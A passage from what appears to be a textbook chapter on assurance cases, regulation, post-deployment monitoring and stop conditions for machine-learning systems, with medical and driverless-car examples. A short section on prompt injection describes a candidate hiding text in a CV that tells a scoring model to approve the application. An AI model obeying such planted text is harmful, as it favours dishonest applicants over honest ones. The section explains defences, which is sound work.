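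## Making the case for release and keeping it valid in use

After testing, the deployer has audits, scores, attack results and perhaps a few proofs. Someone still has to decide whether they show that the system is safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written such documents, usually called "safety cases".

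### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector catches at least 95% of pneumonia in this hospital's emergency patients". Evidence is a test result, a log or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If the evidence comes from another hospital, for example, the argument has to include grounds for treating the two hospitals' patients and scanners as similar enough.

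The deployer splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Every split adds something that could be false. If reviewers have confidence $c_i$ in each narrow claim, and the broad claim needs all of them, then

$$P(\text{all the claims hold}) \ge 1-\sum_i (1-c_i).$$

A case for release can leave a good deal of doubt about its conclusion even if each of its claims is held with 95% confidence. If the conclusion depends on six such claims, we can be sure of only 70% confidence that all six are true, or 74% if the claims are independent.

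Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases depend on predictable behaviour and a complete list of hazards. Developers discover much of what a neural network does only after training it, so a case for a network relies more on statistics and on comparisons, such as the claim that robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers. Christensen and colleagues describe an exception, an assurance case for an earlier version of the collision-avoidance system with a table of mistakes. The original lookup table serves as the specification, so if the network fully agrees with it, engineers have checked every requirement.

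A well-organized safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the design flaws that led to the fire. The best protection is probably an independent reviewer whose job is to find reasons the claims might be false.

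### An assurance case for a pneumonia detector

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building assurance cases for machine-learned components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out its six stages in a 2021 guide, and each stage produces one part of the argument and the evidence for it.

Suppose two emergency departments want a detector that moves X-rays with signs of pneumonia to the front of the radiologists' queue. Patients it misses may then wait longer than they would without it. The main claim might be that, for adults X-rayed on the listed scanners, the detector does not increase the harm from delayed treatment as long as a radiologist reads every image within 12 hours.

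| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence | Where a reviewer should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The main hazard is a missed patient who waits too long | A hazard analysis and a record of how the departments work | Do radiologists meet the 12-hour limit on a holiday weekend? |
| Safety requirements | A sensitivity of 95% on every listed scanner keeps the hazard tolerable | A calculation that links missed cases to harm | Who chose 95%, and does it hold for patients who deteriorate quickly? |
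| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | An audit of labels, sources and shortcuts | Which attributes did nobody record? |
| Training | The chosen model meets the requirements on the developer's own test set | Training records and scores | Did the developer pick the best of many copies on the same test set? |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements on cases that the developers have never seen | Tests by a separate team, with results by hospital and subgroup | How many ill patients were in each subgroup? |
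| Deployment | The installed system behaves as it did in testing | A silent trial in both departments and a monitoring plan | What happens if an image fails to upload? |

A reviewer should check the arithmetic behind each claim. Suppose the verification team tested the detector on 200 patients with pneumonia and it caught 190. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the true value could easily be 92%. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 95%, the detector could miss at most four of the 200.

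The reviewer should also look for missing claims. The safety requirements used in AMLAS come from the engineers who analysed the wider system. If they misjudged the hazard, even a flawless argument about the network will support the wrong conclusion. AMLAS covers safety rather than security, so the deployer has to add claims about attackers, based on the threat model.

### What regulators require

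Some fields require much of this evidence, while others leave it voluntary. The table compares three sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | US medical-device law | European aviation guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker has to show | Suitable data, and "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and security | For most devices, equivalence to a device already on sale | Learning, data and behaviour that meet set objectives across the operating domain |
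| Pass mark | No number in the Act | No general number; the FDA judges each type of device | Depends on how severe a failure would be |
| Updates | Changes that the first assessment covered need no new one | The FDA can agree to a plan for changes in advance | Changes need renewed evidence of compliance |
| Status | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | In force | Initial guidance, with demonstrations for less critical functions |

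Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and must take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate.

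The Act leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which were late. That delay and slow preparations in member states made compliance harder than expected, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for systems that existing product laws cover. The list includes uses in policing and employment. An X-ray classifier usually falls under the later date because it is a medical device.

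The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the operative text, also changes how manufacturers will show compliance. The body that assesses a medical device under existing product law will check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. The European Commission may also limit some duties, including those on data and accuracy, where product law already gives at least equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggests revising the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws, so a manufacturer planning for 2028 has to follow both.

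Another change affects subgroup testing. Developers may use sensitive personal data, such as records of ethnicity, to find and correct bias if no other data would do and they meet strict safeguards. The omnibus extends this permission to deployers, so a hospital can now use such data to check its own results.

Some systems that meet the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will be legally presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. A deployer still needs to see how the model performed under attack. Medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the X-ray classifier could not rely on this presumption.

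According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a maker can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. If it does, all of the Act's duties apply. This may discourage makers from improving old models, and a buyer in 2029 could still get a system that nobody assessed under the Act.

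**US medical devices.** The FDA clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, of which 668 used this route. The FDA may have cleared the earlier device by comparing it with a still older one, so weak clinical evidence for one device can carry over to later ones. A new type of device can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

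Since 2022, US law has also let makers ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of the pneumonia detector might ask to retrain it on images from two new scanners, with fixed test data and minimum scores for every hospital. If the retrained model passed, the maker could release it without another application, but a version for children would fall outside the plan.

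**European aviation.** The AI Act's main duties do not apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance that adds steps for data and training to the usual ones of specifying, building and verifying a component. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model could perform on new cases than in testing, and for evidence that the model stays stable across the whole operating domain, including rare cases. EASA does not accept statistical testing alone, because no finite test set can cover every input.

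Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect of a failure. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, level B hazardous ones, level C major ones, such as those that greatly increase the crew's workload, and level E failures with no effect on safety. Researchers have shown that learned components can fit the established process up to level C for some uses, including reading runway signs. Christensen and colleagues say standard methods are insufficient above level C.

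Aviation guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. By the earlier formula, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to support the first rate and 3 billion to support the second. A successful demonstration at level C, which covers major failures, is therefore weak evidence that a network could control an airliner.

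Britain is moving towards staged approval of medical AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the medicines regulator MHRA set up, published 44 recommendations in September 2026. The main one is that a new model should start work under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation based on its record, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's "L-plates". The commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life, a way for the public to look up safety incidents, and stronger enforcement powers.

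The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but this has not changed what makers must do today. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that draft guidance on updates was due in December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. Under staged approval, patients in the early stage bear more of the risk, so the rules on supervision, patient numbers and when to stop have to be strict enough to justify using the model on them at all.

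### A device that passed a trial

The trial of IDx-DR is an example of strong evidence gathered before approval. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. The trial, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a short training course, and an outside reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to establish who had the disease.

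The trial's preset pass marks were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people whose results could be analysed, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The system got usable images from 96.1% of people. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route.

This is much better evidence than a high AUC on stored images, because the trial tested the finished system in the kind of clinic, and with the kind of staff, that would use it. But only 198 of the 819 had the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The result beat the pass mark, but the true value could still be slightly below it. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes the system, so the outside graders and preset marks are more important.

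The test missed about one in eight people who had the disease. That may be tolerable because the disease usually develops slowly and patients who test negative are told to return in a year. The same miss rate would be harder to accept for a collapsed lung.

### Three outcome trials for 1,357 devices

Few devices have comparable public evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, listed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries and searched for publications. They linked 34 devices, or 2.5%, to registered trials. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. They found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

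Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that patients would feel, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Another 28 measured accuracy or a similar substitute, and three measured the process of care. Nine reported results by subgroup. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but they class four as retrospective in their table.

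Other counts of how many devices have been clinically tested differ widely. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices* (Hayes, 2025) reports that just over half of 903 devices had a clinical performance study when they were cleared. MedTech Dive describes an earlier study in which about half of the devices with any validation data had been tested prospectively, though only 22 had been tested in randomised trials.

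| Source | Devices examined | What the researchers looked for | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | A linked trial in the US public registry | 34 (2.5%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | Prospective data in the FDA's public summary | 53 (7.7%) |
| MedTech Dive | 292 with validation data | Prospective validation | 148 (51%) |
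| Hayes | 903 | Any clinical performance study at clearance | 505 (56%) |

Given the count of 34, a hospital will rarely find a registered trial of the product it wants to buy. This doesn't mean the other 1,323 devices are untested or unsafe. Makers may have run private studies, some FDA summaries were unavailable, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically search for unregistered studies. There was also no comparison group of ordinary devices, so we can't conclude from the count that AI devices have weaker evidence than others.

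Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths, either. The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy, so it also would not count among the three under these definitions. Good accuracy in the intended clinics may be enough for a device that finds a disease with a proven treatment, provided that patients who test positive get the treatment. An outcome trial matters more when nobody knows whether acting on the device's result helps, for instance when a detector finds tiny abnormalities that might never cause harm.

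The National Academies say that makers of safety-critical systems should show their systems are sufficiently safe before broad use, rather than leave regulators to investigate after accidents. A hospital that finds no suitable trial of a device can ask the maker to pay for one, or run the device silently on its own patients before anyone sees its answers.

### What to record once the system is in use

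Approval doesn't end the need for evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. To find out what went wrong in a particular case, and whether it is happening elsewhere, a hospital needs to record:

- the exact version of the model, its threshold and any written instructions to it
- the input, or a digital fingerprint of it, with the site, scanner and time
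- the score, the answer, and any refusal or failed upload
- the clinician's decision before and after seeing the answer
- the true outcome, with the date on which it became known

The AI Act will require makers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for cases such as a missed cancer discovered a year later, because the logs could already have been deleted.

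An insurer could also check the logs for signs of an attack, such as a sudden rise in one clinic's share of "malignant" moles or a run of nearly identical images that differ by a few brightness levels. Such a run might mean that someone was searching for a change that fools the classifier.

### Detecting drift before the outcomes arrive

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, which makes changes in performance harder to spot. Monitoring the model's outputs is quicker but can be misleading.

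Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people a week with the network from the earlier cost example, which has a sensitivity $s$ of 87% and a specificity $t$ of 90%. If a share $\pi$ of people are ill, the share whom the network flags is

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t).$$

A scanner upgrade then cuts the sensitivity to 70% without changing the specificity.

| Situation | People flagged per 1,000 screened | Ill people per 1,000 cleared |
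|---|---|---|
| Normal, 5% ill | 139 | 7.5 |
| Sensitivity falls to 70%, 5% ill | 130 | 17.2 |
| Network unchanged, 7% ill | 154 | 10.8 |

The serious failure lowers the weekly number of flags by nine, but chance alone typically moves it by about 11, and a harmless seasonal rise in illness has a bigger effect. Monitoring the images themselves might detect the new scanner at once, which is a good reason to check the network, but a change in the images doesn't show whether the network's answers got worse.

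A better method is to give specialists a random sample of the scans that the network cleared. At 250 a week, they would read 1,000 in four weeks, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes a scan. If they find every case, an alarm set at 14 or more missed cases would catch the fall in sensitivity about 81% of the time, and would go off about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. During those four weeks the network would miss about 34 more ill people than before, though the audit would find some of them. A hospital that can't accept that many extra missed cases has to audit more scans, or start with a larger sample after any change of equipment.

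Counting over fixed periods also delays the alarm. A running total, known as a CUSUM (cumulative sum), can react sooner. After each audited scan, the hospital updates

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ S_{\text{old}} + w),$$

where $w$ is larger for results that are more likely under the failure than under normal performance. With the rates in the table, each missed case adds about 0.83 and each correct clearance subtracts about 0.01. The alarm goes off when $S$ passes a limit, which the hospital chooses by simulating how often it would get false alarms. A few misses close together can trigger it within days.

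True outcomes are still useful when they arrive, but the sample is biased because doctors usually investigate flagged patients and send cleared ones home. Suppose the network catches 87 of 100 ill people, and only three of the 13 it missed come back to the same hospital. The records will show 87 caught out of 90, a sensitivity of 97% instead of the true 87%. The random audit corrects for this because it includes people whom nobody would otherwise have checked.

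Recent outcomes can also mislead, because the sickest patients often get a diagnosis first. Last month's known cases are therefore not typical of last month's patients. The hospital should compare groups after the same follow-up time, for example the outcomes of March's patients after 30 days with those of January's patients after 30 days.

### When an update voids earlier evidence

Monitoring often leads to an update, which can invalidate some of the evidence in the assurance case. How much of the evidence is affected depends on what changed.

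| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm threshold | Sensitivity, specificity and the number of cases referred to staff | AUC and the data audit |
| Retraining, even on the same data | All tests of the network, including subgroup results, attacks and certificates | The hazard analysis and, if the data are unchanged, the data audit |
| New scanner or hospital | Accuracy, calibration and subgroup results there | Results for the old sites |
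| New published attack | Attack tests | Accuracy on unaltered inputs |
| New instructions or a supplier's update to a rented model | All tests of the model's behaviour | The hazard analysis |

Retraining has such a large effect because copies of a model with the same test score can behave differently, as experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed. An unchanged score can also hide new errors. If the old and new versions each get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and 300 of those errors are the same, the new version fails on 200 cases that the old one got right. Specialists should read those 200 cases before release, because clinicians who have learned where the old version fails will not expect the new errors.

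Lee and colleagues raise a harder problem for systems built on another company's language model. The supplier may change the model without notice, so the deployer can't keep the tested version fixed. For a high-stakes use, the contract should give the deployer a fixed version and time to test its replacement. Without such terms, most of the evidence in a hospital's assurance case could stop applying to the model in use without anyone there knowing.

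### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have invested in a system tend to find reasons to keep it running after an incident, so the deployer should write down the stop conditions before release. For the pneumonia detector, these could include a CUSUM alarm that specialists confirm, any sign of tampering, a single death after the detector missed a case and the radiologist did not read it in time, or a backlog that pushes reading times beyond 12 hours. The plan should name a person who can switch the detector off without asking the manager whose budget depends on it.

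Stopping use of a system also requires another way to do the work. A radiology department that has cut its staff because the network clears half the scans can't simply go back to reading all of them. The original decision to deploy should account for the cost of keeping spare capacity.

Waymo's freeway service shows how stopping a deployed system works in practice. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Sataua's report in *Fortune*, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

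The warning here was behaviour that could have killed a road worker, rather than a crash. A good list of stop conditions includes such behaviour as well as actual harm. Several cars making the same mistake is more worrying than one, because it suggests a fault in the shared software that could affect every car.

For the same reason, the nationwide pause was the right response to a problem seen in one state. Limiting the pause to freeways is defensible only with an argument that the fault would not cause similar danger on city streets, where cars also meet road works and police directing traffic. Lower speeds there would make a mistake less severe but wouldn't prevent the car from misreading the scene.

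Resuming a paused deployment needs its own conditions, particularly after a second pause in one year. For Waymo, these might include finding out why the cars entered the closure, testing the fix on closures with many different layouts, and checking that it doesn't make the cars stop dangerously for harmless cones. A few thousand freeway miles without an incident would be weak evidence that the fix works, because a car may encounter very few full closures in that distance.

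Waymo issued two safety recalls in November. Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one still had no fix at the end of the month. A recall of a driverless car can be a software update, so the car may not have to come off the road. Until a fix is available, the operator has to keep the cars out of the conditions that cause the fault or show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Either way, the operator has to change the assurance case the same day, because a claim in it is now known to be false.

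## Deciding whether to confine deep learning to uses where errors are tolerable

Anyone who writes an assurance case for a neural network assumes that good enough evidence could justify using it where errors can kill people. Some critics doubt this and would limit deep learning to jobs such as recommending films, where a mistake does little harm. They would use other methods to diagnose patients or control vehicles.

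### Good approximations that are easy to fool

Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that deep learning systems handle a large part of a task well but are "easily fooled". One network mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and another described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator. Researchers had known about this weakness for four years without finding a robust solution.

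Marcus thinks these failures all happen because a network does well on cases close to its training examples and worse on cases further away. It therefore suits stable tasks with plenty of data and a limited set of answers. Aircraft engineers build complex systems from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee. A network is hard to engineer with because its developers can't give comparable guarantees for unfamiliar data.

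Progress has overtaken many of the predictions Marcus made in the same paper about what deep learning would be able to do. He thought the field might be "approaching a wall" and had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Today's language models, which are deep networks, answer such questions easily.

The argument about trust has held up much better. Even the most robust image classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard make many mistakes under attack. A superhuman program for the board game Go also lost to opponents that amateurs could beat. Marcus had earlier given Go as an example of the stable world that suits deep learning, because its rules never change. But a stable task does not make a network trustworthy if an opponent chooses the positions it faces.

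Marcus calls deep learning "one tool among many" and warns that its opacity could be a liability in medical diagnosis or financial trading, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should ban it from high-stakes work. His argument would justify a ban only if nothing outside the network could contain its errors. Some systems can contain them, such as the simulated car whose lidar safety layer stopped it every time the network missed an obstacle in its lane.

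### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and proposes restrictions on black box models, which Rudin defines as models that are either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Developers often build a second model to explain the first, but the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow directly.

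The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

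A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Two otherwise identical prisoners could get different parole decisions because of a typing error.

Rudin gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. A limited dataset usually allows many different models to perform about equally well, and if the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues treat this abundance as a danger, but Rudin sees it as a chance to choose a model that people can check.

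Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs just as well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

These rules make sense for data in tables, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. But COMPAS is weaker evidence about deep learning, because experts designed it without machine learning and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is mainly an argument against secrecy and needless complexity.

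Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains with images and proposes a modified network. During training, it picks out parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new picture by scoring how closely its parts resemble the prototypes and adding up the scores. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they modify.

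A prototype network could help expose a visible shortcut. If its prototype of pneumonia were a hospital's metal token, a radiologist would notice. But the similarity scores still come from a deep network whose calculations are hard to interpret. Two patches of lung might match because of an invisible scanner trace, and the radiologist would find the match convincing.

Nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise medical notes as well as a large language model does. Rudin's stricter rule applies only when an equally good alternative exists, so it would allow the language model. Simple models can also perform poorly, as the first Epic sepsis model did when it missed most of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A deployer buying a model for tabular data should still ask for the comparison in Rudin's weaker rule, because the comparison takes little effort and may show that the network is unnecessary.

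### When a language model is the wrong tool

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives narrower advice about prompt injection, in which text from a stranger acts as an instruction. Since developers may never be able to prevent it completely, David C recommends reducing both the chance of an attack and the damage it could do. If the remaining risk is too great for the system's security, a language model may be unsuitable.

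To estimate the damage, a deployer should imagine giving the attacker direct access to everything the model can control. If a model that reads a company's incoming email can only sort messages into folders, the worst result is a misfiled message. If it can also pay invoices, a stranger might be able to take the company's money by sending the right email. The model may be equally easy to fool in both cases, but fooling it does serious harm only if it can pay invoices.

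David C passes on a simple rule for limiting the damage. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Ordinary software has to enforce this, because the model can't be relied on to follow the rule. For example, while the model reads a stranger's email, the software would block its access to the payment system.

This rule is less useful when the model's answer is what the attacker wants. David C describes a recruiting system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides text telling the model to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to any other tool. The employer would have to limit the harm another way, such as having a person read the CVs, or stop using a language model to score them.

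### Lives lost by waiting

Restrictions can also cost lives. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's study of test mileage, and David Groves estimated this cost for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

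| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes a report's general finding that introducing the vehicles early saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions examined, and in the long term under all of them.

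The result depends much more on how the cars improve than on how safe they are at first. In the early scenario, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. A simplified version of the model, where use grows linearly and the number of deaths without the cars stays constant, gives almost the same ratio between the two scenarios. In this version, 93% of the early policy's benefit comes after 2035, when the cars are already that safe and far more of them are on the road than under the late policy. If the early cars had stayed only 10% safer, they would have saved about a fifth as many lives as the late ones.

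Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn mainly by driving, so widespread use makes them safer sooner. Waymo's record suggests that a small fleet can learn a lot too. Its cars already injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers, although their total mileage is less than 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. Permitting small fleets may therefore be better than either allowing the sale of barely safer cars to everyone or keeping them off the road until 2040.

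Regulators would also struggle to identify a car that is 10% safer than human drivers. By RAND's own method, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 22 billion miles of driving. Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. A regulator who tried to approve cars once they were 10% safer could easily approve some that were more dangerous than human drivers.

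Kalra warns that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would, and thinks the right policy probably lies between the two extremes. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, though RAND says this had no influence on the report. The model gives strong grounds for not demanding near-perfection, but only weak grounds for approving cars that are barely safer than human drivers.

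### A randomised trial in breast screening

The evidence is stronger in breast screening because researchers have tested deep learning there in a large randomised trial. In the Swedish MASAI trial, half of the 105,934 women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

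The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
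|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers compared with 93, but chance could easily explain that difference. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. Lund University also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

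The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, while others might never have caused problems, so treating them would have harmed patients without helping them. These results don't include deaths from breast cancer, so they can't show how much the extra detections helped.

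The trial is still good evidence against a blanket rule. A ban on deep learning in high-stakes medicine would have blocked a system that kept the rate of interval cancers within the planned limit, raised sensitivity and left radiologists more time for other patients. But a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the program could safely work alone.

### What makes an error tolerable?

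Whether an error rate is tolerable depends partly on what would happen without the system. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that researchers developed machine learning mostly for low-stakes uses, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas even one error could be too many in a high-stakes decision. Taken literally, a standard of no errors would also rule out people. In the standard arm of the MASAI trial, screening by two radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers.

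Whether an error is tolerable also depends on what happens after it. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at the mammogram when the score was wrong, but the same score could be fatal in a programme that sent women home without a radiologist checking their mammograms.

The people who decide that an error is tolerable are often not the ones it harms. Rudin notes that a prisoner could serve years too long because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. A deployer should therefore consult the people whom errors would harm, or their representatives, before calling a use low-stakes.

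Rare errors can still do a lot of harm if enough people use the same model. Suppose an app answers 100 million routine health questions a day, and one answer in a million seriously harms someone. The app would harm 36,500 people a year, while a hospital network that seriously harmed 1% of its 5,000 annual patients would harm 50. The hospital network's error rate is far higher, but a regulator who looked only at hospitals would miss most of the harm. The app's benefits also add up across its users, so its size is a reason to examine it closely rather than to ban it.

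A use can also become dangerous when circumstances change. On most days, slight errors in an air quality app hardly matter. But during the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed results from a private company's machine learning model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, when other models indicated it was dangerously bad. Rudin points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a free, well-tested index.

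An attacker can cause the same kind of change on purpose. If a recruiter's model misjudges one CV at random, the employer might waste an hour on an unsuitable interview. But if candidates learn that hidden text in a CV fools the model, dishonest candidates will take interviews from honest ones. When judging a use, a deployer should consider how badly the model could plausibly perform on its worst day and what the most motivated attacker could do, as well as the model's average error.

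### Limits on function, operating domain and autonomy

The same network can be acceptable in one role and dangerous in another, so a deployer can **restrict the network's function** instead of restricting the technology. In MASAI, for example, the network sorted mammograms and marked suspicious areas but didn't make the final decision. Such limits tend to weaken over time. If a hospital cuts its radiologists because the network seems reliable, a score meant to set how many radiologists read each mammogram may end up determining whether anyone reads it carefully.

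**Restricting the operating domain** means limiting where and when the network may act. Waymo did this when it stopped driverless freeway rides but kept its cars on city streets. This works only if the operator has evidence that the network works safely in the remaining conditions and can tell when the system leaves them.

**Restricting autonomy** means requiring a person to make or approve the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But a person's approval does little to prevent errors if they are inattentive, like the supervisor in the Uber car, or have no time to check.

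### Uses that EU law prohibits

The EU AI Act restricts uses regardless of the technology behind them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain kinds of social scoring, predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It also bans inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Replacing a neural network with an interpretable model would not make these uses legal, and for most of them, neither would better accuracy.

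A law can combine several limits, as the Act does for police face recognition. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed its own law allowing it. They also need permission from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can request it up to 24 hours after starting. They can't make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

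The Act treats searches of recorded images as high-risk instead of banning them, even though a false match in one can also lead to an arrest. The British police system whose false-match rates differed so widely between groups performs this kind of search, but the Act doesn't apply in Britain.

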